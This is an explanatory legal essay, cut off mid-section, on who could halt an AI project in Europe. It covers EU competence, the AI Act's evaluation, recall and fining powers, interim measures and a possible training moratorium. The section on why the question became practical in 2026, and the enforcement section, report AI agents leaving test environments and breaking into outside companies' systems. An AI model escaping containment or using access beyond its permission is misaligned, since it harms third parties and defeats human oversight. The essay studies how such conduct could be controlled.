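# Who could stop an AI project in Europe? EU competence limits and national emergency law

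## Who holds power over AI projects in Europe, and what would count as a halt?

The European Union's 27 member states have given some of their law-making powers to common institutions and kept the rest. Artificial intelligence involves both sets of powers. A company that sells access to an AI model across Europe is trading in the single market, where the EU sets many of the product rules. But its offices and machines are in particular states, whose governments run the police and emergency services. Whether an order for the company to stop training or running a model would be lawful depends on who gives it and on what grounds.

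### The institutions

Two treaties divide powers among the EU's institutions. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), the European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes almost all EU legislation and oversees the application of EU law, and its members may not take instructions from any government. The Council and the European Parliament then adopt, amend or reject its proposals. The Council has one minister from each member state, and EU citizens elect the Parliament directly every five years. The Court of Justice interprets the treaties and rules on whether the other institutions have complied with them.

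The European Council is a separate body from the Council. It brings together the heads of state or government, who set the EU's political direction, normally by consensus. It has no legislative function, so national leaders at a summit can ask for a law on AI but cannot pass one.

Ministers in the Council usually vote by qualified majority. A proposal needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the members (and no fewer than fifteen), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four members, so Germany, France and Italy could not block a Commission proposal on AI without a fourth government, even though together they have nearly half of the EU's people.

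### What the EU may and may not do

The EU may act only where the member states have given it power in the treaties, a rule known as conferral. All other powers stay with the states. Each EU law therefore needs a legal basis, a treaty article that authorises the law and sets the procedure for adopting it. The treaties contain no article on AI. The EU based the AI Act of 2024 chiefly on its power to make the single market work, so the Act is mostly a law about products.

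The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) lists the EU's powers by strength. In areas of exclusive competence, such as customs and trade policy, only the EU may legislate, so no member state could put its own tariff on imported AI chips. The single market is an area of shared competence, where both levels may legislate, but the states only to the extent that the EU has not. Once EU law has fixed the safety duties of companies selling large AI models, a national parliament has little room to write different ones. In industry and civil protection, the EU may only support and coordinate. It can help a state fight a forest fire, but it cannot replace the states' differing civil protection laws with a single EU rule, which is called harmonisation. In research, the EU may run programmes without taking any power away from the states, so an EU grant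 for AI safety research leaves every government free to conduct its own research policy.

The EU's power to order a halt depends on how the order is classified. An order to stop a dangerous training run could be classified as a single market measure, civil protection or research policy. The company's lawyers would presumably contest the classification first.

Two principles limit how the EU uses the powers it has. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains that subsidiarity applies outside the areas of exclusive competence and protects the states' ability to act for themselves. The EU should step in only when the states cannot do the job well enough and the EU can do it better. EU action on a model sold online in 27 countries meets that test far more easily than EU action on a fire in one data centre. Proportionality means that an EU measure may not exceed what its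 purpose requires. If a company could fix a fault by sealing off its test network, a permanent ban on the model would go too far.

Under the principle of primacy, a valid EU rule prevails over a conflicting national rule, as the Court of Justice held in *Costa v ENEL* in 1964. If EU law entitled a company to sell a product throughout the single market, a national ban on selling it would fail in court unless the government could rely on an exception.

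Governments are most likely to invoke the exception in Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State." Without that clause, who could stop an AI project would be a fairly ordinary question of single market law. The clause makes the question hard because a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) is a commercial product that may also be able to break into computer networks. The treaties do not define national security. One government might invoke the clause to stop a project that EU law permits, and another might invoke it to shield a project that the Commission wants to stop. However, Article 4(3) obliges member states to refrain from anything that could jeopardise the EU's objectives, and the Court of Justice has declined to treat the national security clause as a blanket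 exemption from EU law.

The EU also has some role in security, because its common foreign and security policy covers all questions of the Union's own security. But member governments must decide that policy unanimously, with few exceptions, so a single government can usually block a decision. They also cannot adopt legislation under it.

### Four acts that people call a halt

Strictly, a halt is an order that stops the training or running of an AI model. People use the word more broadly in public debate, and much of the confusion about European powers comes from treating four different acts as one.

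The mildest halt is to keep a model off the market. EU product law mostly regulates "placing on the market", which is when a seller first makes a product available in the EU. An authority can forbid that step or order the product's withdrawal afterwards. The Commission has had a power of this kind over the largest AI models since August 2026. The company loses its European customers, but it can go on training, use the model in its own offices and sell access in America. This kind of halt therefore does very little about what a model might do during testing.

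An order to stop a training run would halt the project earlier, before there is a product to sell. A company trains a frontier model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's numerical parameters, and engineers save copies along the way. After a stop order, the company would still have the latest saved copy. Unless the order also covered the copies, the company could run the partly trained model or send it abroad and continue training there. If a model has finished training and staff use it internally, stopping that use would require a separate order against running it.

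An authority could also cut off compute, the chips and data centres on which companies train and run their models. It could direct the order to the data centre operator, a cloud provider, a chip supplier or the electricity company instead of the developer, so the order would work even if the developer refused to cooperate. However, it could also disrupt other customers who use the same data centre, and a developer with money may find machines elsewhere.

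Last, a government could take control of the company. In a trusteeship, for instance, the state administers a firm while its owners keep their title. The administrator would have the staff and passwords to end the training run and secure the saved copies. This measure interferes most with the owners' rights, but it too is not a halt until the administrator orders one, and a government that has just taken control of a frontier model might prefer to keep the project going.

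### An invented case

Suppose a company with its seat in member state A is training a frontier model on American-designed chips in a data centre in member state B. The company has not yet released the model but plans to sell access to it across the EU.

No single authority has power over the whole project. State A has power over the company, including its directors, shares and registered office. The building, power supply and machines are in State B, whose police could enter the site. The United States can influence the supply of chips through its export rules. The other 25 member states have nothing to act on until the company offers the model to their residents. The Commission's best basis for acting is the planned sale, because it brings the project within the single market.

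A and B may also disagree. A's government might see the company as a national asset while B's security service concludes that the model is dangerous. Each could cite the national security clause, which leaves each state responsible for its own security, but the clause would not allow either to send officials into the other's territory. The Commission would have to find a legal basis to stop the training and not just the sale.

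The EU has AI developers and large computers of its own, but most frontier training takes place elsewhere. Its best-known developer is Mistral, a French firm whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was one of two outside speakers whom EU leaders invited to their AI summit in November 2026. Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, Germany, makes image models. The EU's large machines include JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, which runs on Nvidia chips. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that when the Commission's president spoke of shaping the AI race in September, sceptics in the European Parliament replied that most leading developers are based outside the EU. A steering note for the November summit described the EU's reliance on overseas providers for computing, chips and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to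 Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026).

The Commission wants to change this with seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that the plan has yet to get properly under way because member states are still fighting over competitiveness spending in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. So for now, an order to stop training would affect few frontier runs in Europe, whereas an order to keep a model off the European market could affect every leading laboratory that sells there. If the gigafactories fill up with frontier projects, orders to stop training will affect more runs, and the powers of the states that host them will matter much more.

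### Why the question became practical in 2026

For years, halting an AI project in Europe was an academic question. During 2026, several developers reported that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had left their test environments and reached the systems of outside companies. Google disclosed on 18 September that one of its models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). These models were being tested, and the limited harm they caused did not depend on anyone having bought the product. Control over sales, the most familiar tool of European law, therefore fits such cases awkwardly.

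Industry leaders had by then begun to ask for a slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging rival laboratories to "pace the frontier", meaning to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He also wanted outside evaluators to work within the laboratories and the American government to grant an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely.

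Four days after the essay, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the phrase in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. Chief executives were saying it was time to slow down on "self-recursive" models, meaning AI that improves itself, and she drew the conclusion for governments: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (LaCasse, *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*). In its own summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promises only to bring the main laboratories together and discuss how Europe can support the industry's efforts, which falls well short of a power to make companies slow down. Von der Leyen named no date and no companies.

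In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed von der Leyen's directness about danger. But he said Brussels still had no credible answer to what it would do about a system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control.

The heads of government discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November. Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) describes this as their first dedicated strategic discussion of the subject. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI, joined Mensch as a speaker. Most of what came out of the meeting concerned money. Von der Leyen expected the seven gigafactories to mobilise around 30 billion euros and put the cost of Europe's wider technological ambitions at 500 billion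 or more. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that António Costa, the European Council's president, stressed supervision and international cooperation and said that the EU would return to AI governance in February 2027. The meeting was informal, and the European Council cannot legislate even at a formal one.

The Commission holds that it does not need a new power. When asked in September about Amodei's proposal, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission also told Soares that developers' duties under the AI Act begin when a model's large pre-training run starts. Those duties do not by themselves give anyone the power to stop the training, and the legal experts Soares consulted disagreed about how far the Commission's enforcement powers reach when a model is still in testing.

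## What can the Commission order under the AI Act?

The Commission's claim to have everything in place depends on Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these articles against providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop models capable of many different tasks and put them on the market. The Commission can ask these companies for information, test their models, request that they change or withdraw a model, and fine them if they refuse. Its AI Office does most of the supervision. National authorities have no equivalent role because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models.

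The heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Their providers must assess and reduce dangers that could affect the EU as a whole. According to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026), the Commission says these dangers include cyberattacks, nuclear and biological incidents, and loss of control over a model. The frontier model in the invented case would almost certainly fall into this category.

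The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its published answer to companies' questions. The formal powers are for cases that the dialogues do not settle.

### Information and access

Under Article 91, the AI Office can require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of its training data and other evidence of compliance. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) calls this power the foundation of the system, since the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about a company's models. The documents can reveal how a company contains its models during tests, but requesting them does not interrupt a project. The Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer.

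If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can examine the model itself under the conditions set out in *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. It may then evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may also request access through an API (the interface customers' software normally uses to reach a model) or by other technical means, including source code.

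In July 2026, the European Commission set out the limits of this access in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Evaluators can ask for a model's weights (the numerical parameters set in training), access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. An evaluation team could therefore see most of what the company's own safety team sees. But the access is for evaluation, and Article 92 gives evaluators no power to shut down a model that alarms them.

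### Measures up to a recall

The power closest to a halt is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request that a provider do any of the following:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and, for companies outside the EU, the appointment of a representative;
- take mitigation measures, meaning steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU;
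- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Oddly, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for mitigation, but not before it can request a recall, which is the most drastic measure. A court would apply the principle of proportionality, however, so the Commission would find it hard to justify a recall without having tested the model.

A recall works for a model that customers reach over the internet, since the provider can cut off their access. If the provider has published the weights, it cannot recover copies that others have downloaded. Like any market ban, a recall does not stop training or internal use.

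The mitigation clause might reach further, because Article 93 does not list the measures that count as mitigation. If evaluators found that a model could break out of its test network, the Commission could ask the company to disconnect the model from the internet, and might argue that containing the risk requires a pause in training. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which mitigation measures they can require, and suggested limits on internet access until a company has dealt with the safety problem. He counted market restriction among the Act's strongest tools but saw limits to it, since a provider can reply that it has fixed the fault, or that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

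Article 93 also allows for a settlement. Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers mitigation measures, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. A company could, for example, promise to pause a training run. If it broke the promise, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed. This may be the Commission's most realistic way to secure a halt under the Act, but it requires the company's agreement.

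### Fines

A company can refuse a request under Article 93, but it risks a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, withholds or falsifies information, denies access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine in each case is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

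Article 101 sets no lower maximum fine for failing to provide information or access. A developer that withholds either from the AI Office therefore risks as large a fine as one that keeps selling a model after a request to recall it. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these failures, 1 per cent of turnover or 7.5 million euros, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, places those figures in Article 99, where they apply to companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify AI products.

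Christoph estimates that a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would exceed 9 billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent company. But the company in the invented case has not yet released its model. If it earns little from other products, its maximum fine would be 15 million euros, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Its investors might well decide to pay the fine and continue the project.

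Many regulators deal with such defiance through periodic penalties, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules on fixing the amount, but the clause that gives the Commission its power covers only fines. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

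### Urgent interim measures

The Commission gave itself a quicker power in Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026. It may order interim (temporary) measures before it opens proceedings. To do so, it must find prima facie, or on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has infringed the Act. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

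The Commission could therefore forbid the invented company's launch before any customer had access. But if the company had met all its duties under the Act, the Commission would have no infringement on which to base the order, even if the model was dangerous.

CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked the Commission to delete the provision while it was still a draft. It argued in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the AI Act and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance grant such powers only over AI systems (applications such as chatbots), not over the models inside them. An order against one model could disrupt many other companies' applications, and CCIA Europe thought it might be technically unworkable for open-source models. It also objected that a company would have no right to be heard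 before the order.

The objection's main legal argument is that Regulation 2026/1755 is an implementing act, which the Commission uses to apply an existing EU law. Such an act cannot create a power that that law does not contain. The Commission lengthened the minimum time for written replies from 14 days in the draft to 21, but kept the interim measures.

The two provisions that the regulation cites as its authority give little support for interim measures. Article 92(6) of the Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations, including the choice of experts. Article 101(6) requires it to adopt arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither mentions interim measures. An order to keep a model off the market is not part of an evaluation, and if the Commission issues it before fining proceedings open, it is hard to describe as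 an arrangement for those proceedings. The regulation's preamble gives reasons for the rules on model access, hearings and time limits, but none for interim measures.

In the same month, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over certain AI systems. It also included the procedural rights whose absence CCIA had criticised. The legislators could have added a similar power over models but did not, which supports CCIA's reading.

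The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to seek a market restriction, so an interim order only brings the restriction forward. It could also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases because it needed them to make its final decisions effective, even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. But in competition cases the Commission could order a company to end an infringement, whereas under Article 93 it can only request a restriction and fine a refusal. Its interim power would therefore be stronger than its final one. On the text, CCIA seems to have the better argument. Still, EU courts presume that the Commission's acts are lawful until a court annuls them, so a company that ignored an interim order would risk the courts upholding it.

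The dispute matters less where a company sells its own chatbot or agent. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office has exclusive competence over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It could act against the product under the Omnibus powers, which nobody disputes on this ground. However, the Act's main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Where a company sells only access to its model and other firms build the applications, the Commission would need Article 5(3) more.

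### Do these powers reach a model still in training?

The Commission interprets the duties that begin with the pre-training run as lasting until the provider retires the model. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing a model of this class. That requirement would make little sense if the Act applied only from the day of sale.

Other lawyers start from the Act's scope, which covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. *Article 2*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts research, testing and development before that point. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel, one of the experts who spoke to Soares, called the Act "product legislation" built around such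 market concepts. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission might argue that it does not protect a model that breaks into a stranger's network, though "testing in real-world conditions" describes a planned trial better than an accident.

A middle position is that the duties cover training but become enforceable only when the company sells the model. The Commission could then fine the company for duties it neglected during training, within five years of the conduct. This would encourage careful training but give no one the power to interrupt it.

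The company in State A could therefore expect questions from the Commission during training, and possibly an order not to launch. If the Commission told it to stop the training run in State B, the company would have good grounds to challenge the order.

### The national security exclusion

The Commission may have no power over a model, even one that is ready for use, if a state wants it for its own security. Article 2(3), the national security exclusion, exempts certain AI systems from the Act. It also leaves member states' national security powers unchanged, whichever body a state entrusts with the work.

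The Act exempts a system only in so far as it is marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. For example, it applies to targeting software that a contractor builds for a defence ministry and sells to nobody else. If the contractor also offers the software to airports for crowd control, the software is no longer marketed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

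Many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. The Act can apply to one use of a system and not another, depending on who is using it and for what. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* reproduces the Act's explanation of how to treat such systems, which courts can use to interpret Article 2(3). A provider that markets a system for both purposes must comply with the Act, but an army can use that system for defence without being subject to it. If an army lends a military system to a civilian relief operation, even briefly, that use comes under the Act and the user must ensure the system complies. If an intelligence service adopts a commercial chatbot, the service's use is exempt, but the provider's ordinary business is not.

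Police work does not fall under the national security exclusion, because Recital 24 says the Act covers law enforcement and public security. A system that searches for terrorist suspects might serve national security in one office and public security in another. According to a contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, the two will probably be hard to separate, and it is doubtful that the exclusion is consistent with the Court of Justice's case law.

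The Act's exclusions for military and security uses refer only to AI systems, whereas the research exemptions in the same article refer to both systems and models. The Commission could therefore argue that it can still supervise a general-purpose model even when every system built on it is military. This argument would rarely succeed, because a model that a company trains for one government and never markets does not meet the Act's basic condition for supervision, and the clause that preserves national powers applies in any case.

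State A could protect the hypothetical project from the Commission by cancelling the planned sale and reserving the model for its intelligence service. The Commission would then have little power left under the AI Act to intervene.

Article 2(3) is much less helpful to State B, which wants to stop the project. The exclusion depends on the AI system's purpose, so a model for office work does not become a national security system just because a minister considers it a threat. State B could still cite the clause on national powers to argue that the AI Act does not prevent it from closing the data centre. But the clause only limits the effect of the Act, so State B would need a national law that authorised the closure, and its order would have to comply with the rest of EU law.

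### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has a small staff for supervising a worldwide industry. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. McNeil reported in the same week that the office was already adding 38 people, but according to the official, the Commission had only proposed those posts and they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, counted only about 35 people in enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

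The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that they covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot escape. The AI Office separately pressed providers that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

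By then the AI Office had reason to doubt that companies would report problems without being asked. In May, OpenAI models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. According to Soares, writing in September, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required. If the Act required that report, it must apply to at least some events during testing, so the acknowledgement fits the Commission's wider reading of its powers.

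The incidents that summer led to the first inquiries into named companies. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that each had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers objected that the research exemption put testing outside the Act.

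The Commission has not threatened either company with a recall, but its published answer on the August powers mentions recall as an option when dialogue is not enough. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office could ultimately recall a dangerous model already on the EU market. He urged the Commission to give the office political support and more resources.

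Political support may be harder to secure. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google 890 million euros under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. A penalty against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably draw the same response.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission fines a company on that basis, the company can ask the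 Court of Justice to decide whether the Act covers internal research.

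## Could the EU pass a moratorium on training frontier models?

The EU's legislators could settle the dispute over what the AI Act means for internal research by passing a new law. The most drastic option is a moratorium, which would forbid companies to train frontier models for a set period or until regulators accept that they can do so safely. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains four possible legal bases for a moratorium, all written for other purposes: Article 114 on the single market, Article 122 on economic emergencies, Article 352 on gaps in the EU's powers, and Article 215 on sanctions.

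### What the single market article allows

Article 114, the AI Act's main legal basis, lets the Parliament and the Council harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market, and no single government has a veto. Governments and companies that dislike a law based on it therefore often argue in court that the law has little to do with the market.

Germany made that argument successfully about tobacco. In 1998 an EU directive banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, over Germany's opposition. Germany told the Court of Justice that advertising at the point of sale, the one form still allowed, made up only 2 per cent of the industry's advertising spending, so the directive destroyed the trade in tobacco advertising instead of helping it.

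In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), known as *Tobacco Advertising*, the European Court of Justice held that the article gives the EU no general power to regulate the market, because such a power would contradict the principle of conferral. A law based on the article must genuinely improve the market by removing obstacles to trade or "appreciable" distortions of competition. Legislators may act before obstacles appear, but the obstacles must be likely and the law must be designed to prevent them.

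Most of the advertising ban failed these tests. Posters, café parasols and ashtrays hardly ever cross borders, so banning tobacco advertisements on them did nothing for trade. The directive also let states impose stricter rules and did not guarantee free movement for products that complied with it. The Court annulled the whole directive. It was the first time the Court had annulled a directive because legislators had exceeded their power to harmonise.

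The judges did indicate that the EU could ban tobacco advertisements in newspapers and magazines, because national restrictions on such advertising were tightening and would probably obstruct trade in these publications. Legislators passed a narrower directive in 2003. Germany challenged that too, and the Court dismissed the case in 2006 (Weißenborn 2007, *Court of Justice of the European Communities*).

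The Court has been more lenient since. *Swedish Match* (2004) concerned an EU ban on the sale of snus, a tobacco that users place under the lip. When the EU first imposed the ban in 1992, two member states had already prohibited such products and a third had adopted a prohibition that was not yet in force. The Court thought more national restrictions were likely, and held that harmonisation can include banning a product, temporarily or for good. In 2016 it upheld a ban on cigarettes with flavours such as menthol, in *Philip Morris* and a parallel case brought by Poland. National rules on flavourings differed, and guidelines under an international tobacco treaty would probably have led to more differences.

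In *Vodafone* (2010), the Court took a broad view of what counts as a likely obstacle. The EU had capped roaming charges for mobile calls. The Court accepted that public anger over the prices would probably have led governments to impose their own price controls, and that uncoordinated controls would have distorted the market. The regulation's limited duration also counted in its favour.

All these laws set general rules. The closest precedent for an emergency order to stop one activity comes from finance. In 2012 the EU allowed its securities agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, to temporarily ban short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom objected that Article 114 could not support binding orders from an agency to private traders, and the Court's advocate general agreed that it was the wrong legal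 basis. But the Court upheld the power in 2014, because states had reacted to the 2008 financial crisis with differing bans and the law set strict conditions. The agency could act only against a cross-border threat to the markets or the financial system that national authorities had not dealt with adequately, and each order lapsed after three months unless renewed.

### The case for a training ban

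Supporters of a moratorium would first point to the prospect of national bans. If one government forbade training above a certain size and its neighbour required a licence, a developer would face different rules in each country. Smuha (2025) writes that fear of such divergence was one of two main motives for the AI Act, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction published with the Act's text. Legislators noted in the Act's preamble that some states had already explored national AI rules.

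National bans would also distort competition, because training would move to wherever it was still legal. In *Tobacco Advertising*, the European Court of Justice recognised that sports events were leaving states that prohibited tobacco sponsorship, and accepted that this could justify an EU ban on some forms of sponsorship. A training run is much easier to move than a sports event, since engineers can copy the saved model to a data centre in another country and continue training there.

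A moratorium would govern how companies make a product, not just how they sell it, but that alone does not put it outside the single market article. In 1991 the Court held that a directive on waste from titanium dioxide factories belonged under that article because pollution rules change production costs. The EU's cosmetics law, which has the same legal basis, goes further by forbidding companies to test cosmetics on animals within the EU, even if they never sell the product. France challenged an earlier version of that ban, but the Court dismissed the case on procedural grounds in 2005 without ruling on the legal basis.

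The AI Act already places duties on developers of large models, and its preamble describes a uniform framework for the development of AI systems as well as their sale and use. A preamble cannot give the EU a power that the treaties withhold, but governments that voted for the Act would find it awkward to argue later that development has nothing to do with the single market.

A moratorium's real aim could be safety, and that would not matter much legally. The Court held in *Tobacco Advertising* that once the conditions for using the article are met, public health may be a decisive factor in legislators' choices about the rules. The article itself requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in its proposals on health and safety.

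### The case against

The opponents' best point is that training is not trade. A company that trains a model in its own data centre and keeps it there sells nothing and sends nothing across a border. A ban on that activity resembles the EU's ban on tobacco advertising on ashtrays, which the Court of Justice annulled. Legislators drew a similar line in 1990, in the EU's first laws on genetically modified organisms. They used the single market article for the directive that covered releasing these organisms into the environment and putting them on the market, but used the treaty's environmental powers for the directive that covered handling modified microbes in laboratories. A moratorium could use those environmental powers only if it had an environmental aim.

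Opponents would add that a total ban does not make trade any easier. The obvious reply is *Swedish Match*, in which the Court upheld a ban on selling snus in most of the EU. But that ban was part of a directive that also set common rules for cigarettes and other tobacco products, which could then circulate more easily. A law that only banned frontier training would have no such benefit. In *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court was willing to accept a ban on certain kinds of sponsorship but not a total ban on advertising.

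The treaties' limits on EU civil protection and research policy also count against a moratorium, as does their ban on harmonising most public health law. In 2000 the Court warned legislators not to use other articles to get round such exclusions. Opponents would say a moratorium does this by presenting a research ban as a market measure. They could also cite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects scientific research and the freedom to conduct a business. These rights are not absolute, and the Court usually gives legislators wide discretion over complex technical risks. But a ban with no end date would be harder to defend than a temporary one.

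Another objection comes from the AI Act's preamble, where legislators wrote that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. If states cannot ban training, differing national bans are unlikely and the EU has nothing to harmonise. Supporters of a moratorium could answer that national bans may still be possible, because the passage concerns AI systems rather than models and the Act exempts research before a product reaches the market. The EU's case for replacing national rules with its own therefore gets stronger the more freedom states have to stop training.

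A Commission proposal would be much easier to defend in court if it cited two or three national training bans, or bills close to adoption, than if it relied on general alarm about AI. The snus ban followed national prohibitions, and the Court could point to a clear trend in the law on press advertising. Without such evidence, a bare ban on all frontier training would be at serious risk of annulment.

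### Versions that would probably survive

The safest law would regulate sale, for example by forbidding companies to put a model on the EU market if they trained it above a certain amount of computation without a licence. The AI Act already has a similar threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The licensing rule would apply wherever the company trained the model, so an American laboratory that wanted European customers would need a licence for a training run above the threshold in Texas.

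The EU could then ban unlicensed training within its borders as a supporting rule. Under *Tobacco Advertising*, a single market law may contain prohibitions that do not themselves help trade if they are needed to stop people from evading those that do. The Commission could argue, for example, that without the ban a company might train an unlicensed model in Europe, keep it in-house, and use it to build smaller models for sale.

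The law would have to guarantee that companies could sell licensed models in every member state, a guarantee the 1998 directive lacked. It would also need to set the conditions for a licence, such as proof that a test environment can contain the model. If no developer could supply that proof, none would get a licence, and frontier training would be unlawful until one did. A licensing law could therefore produce a moratorium in practice, although a regulator that refused every application regardless of its merits would face the same objections as a total ban.

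A milder version would allow training above the threshold under common safety rules and add a safeguard clause. Article 114(10) provides for such clauses, which let a member state take provisional measures for reasons such as public security or the protection of life, subject to EU review. A government that discovered a dangerous run could stop it at once, and the Commission would then decide whether the stop was justified. This version would carry little legal risk because the treaty provides for it, but it would rely on member states to act first.

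Legislators could instead give the AI Office the power to suspend a training run, under the same conditions as in the short-selling law: a serious cross-border threat, a failure by national authorities to deal with it, and an order that expires after three months unless renewed. The AI Office would be in a slightly better legal position than the securities agency was because it is part of the Commission, so the case law limiting how much discretion legislators may give separate agencies would not apply in the same way.

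None of these versions would deal well with a model that a company trains only for its own use, because that is where the link to the market is weakest. Projects that a government runs for its own security raise a separate problem, the national security clause.

In the invented case, a licensing law would bind the company in State A and the data centre in State B even if both governments had voted against it. If the company had no licence when the law took effect, it would have to stop the training run. It could sue in a national court, which would refer the question of validity to the Court of Justice, as an English court did in *Swedish Match*, *Vodafone* and *Philip Morris*. The company would normally have to obey the law until the case was decided.

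### The emergency article

The AI Act took more than three years to pass through the Parliament and the Council. Under Article 122(1), the Council can act without the Parliament, by qualified majority on a Commission proposal. Acting "in a spirit of solidarity" between the states, it may adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular if there are severe difficulties in the supply of certain products. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Impact of the Bundesverfassungsgericht NextGenerationEU’s Judgment on Emergency Energy Regulations* notes that supply problems are only an example, so other economic difficulties can qualify.

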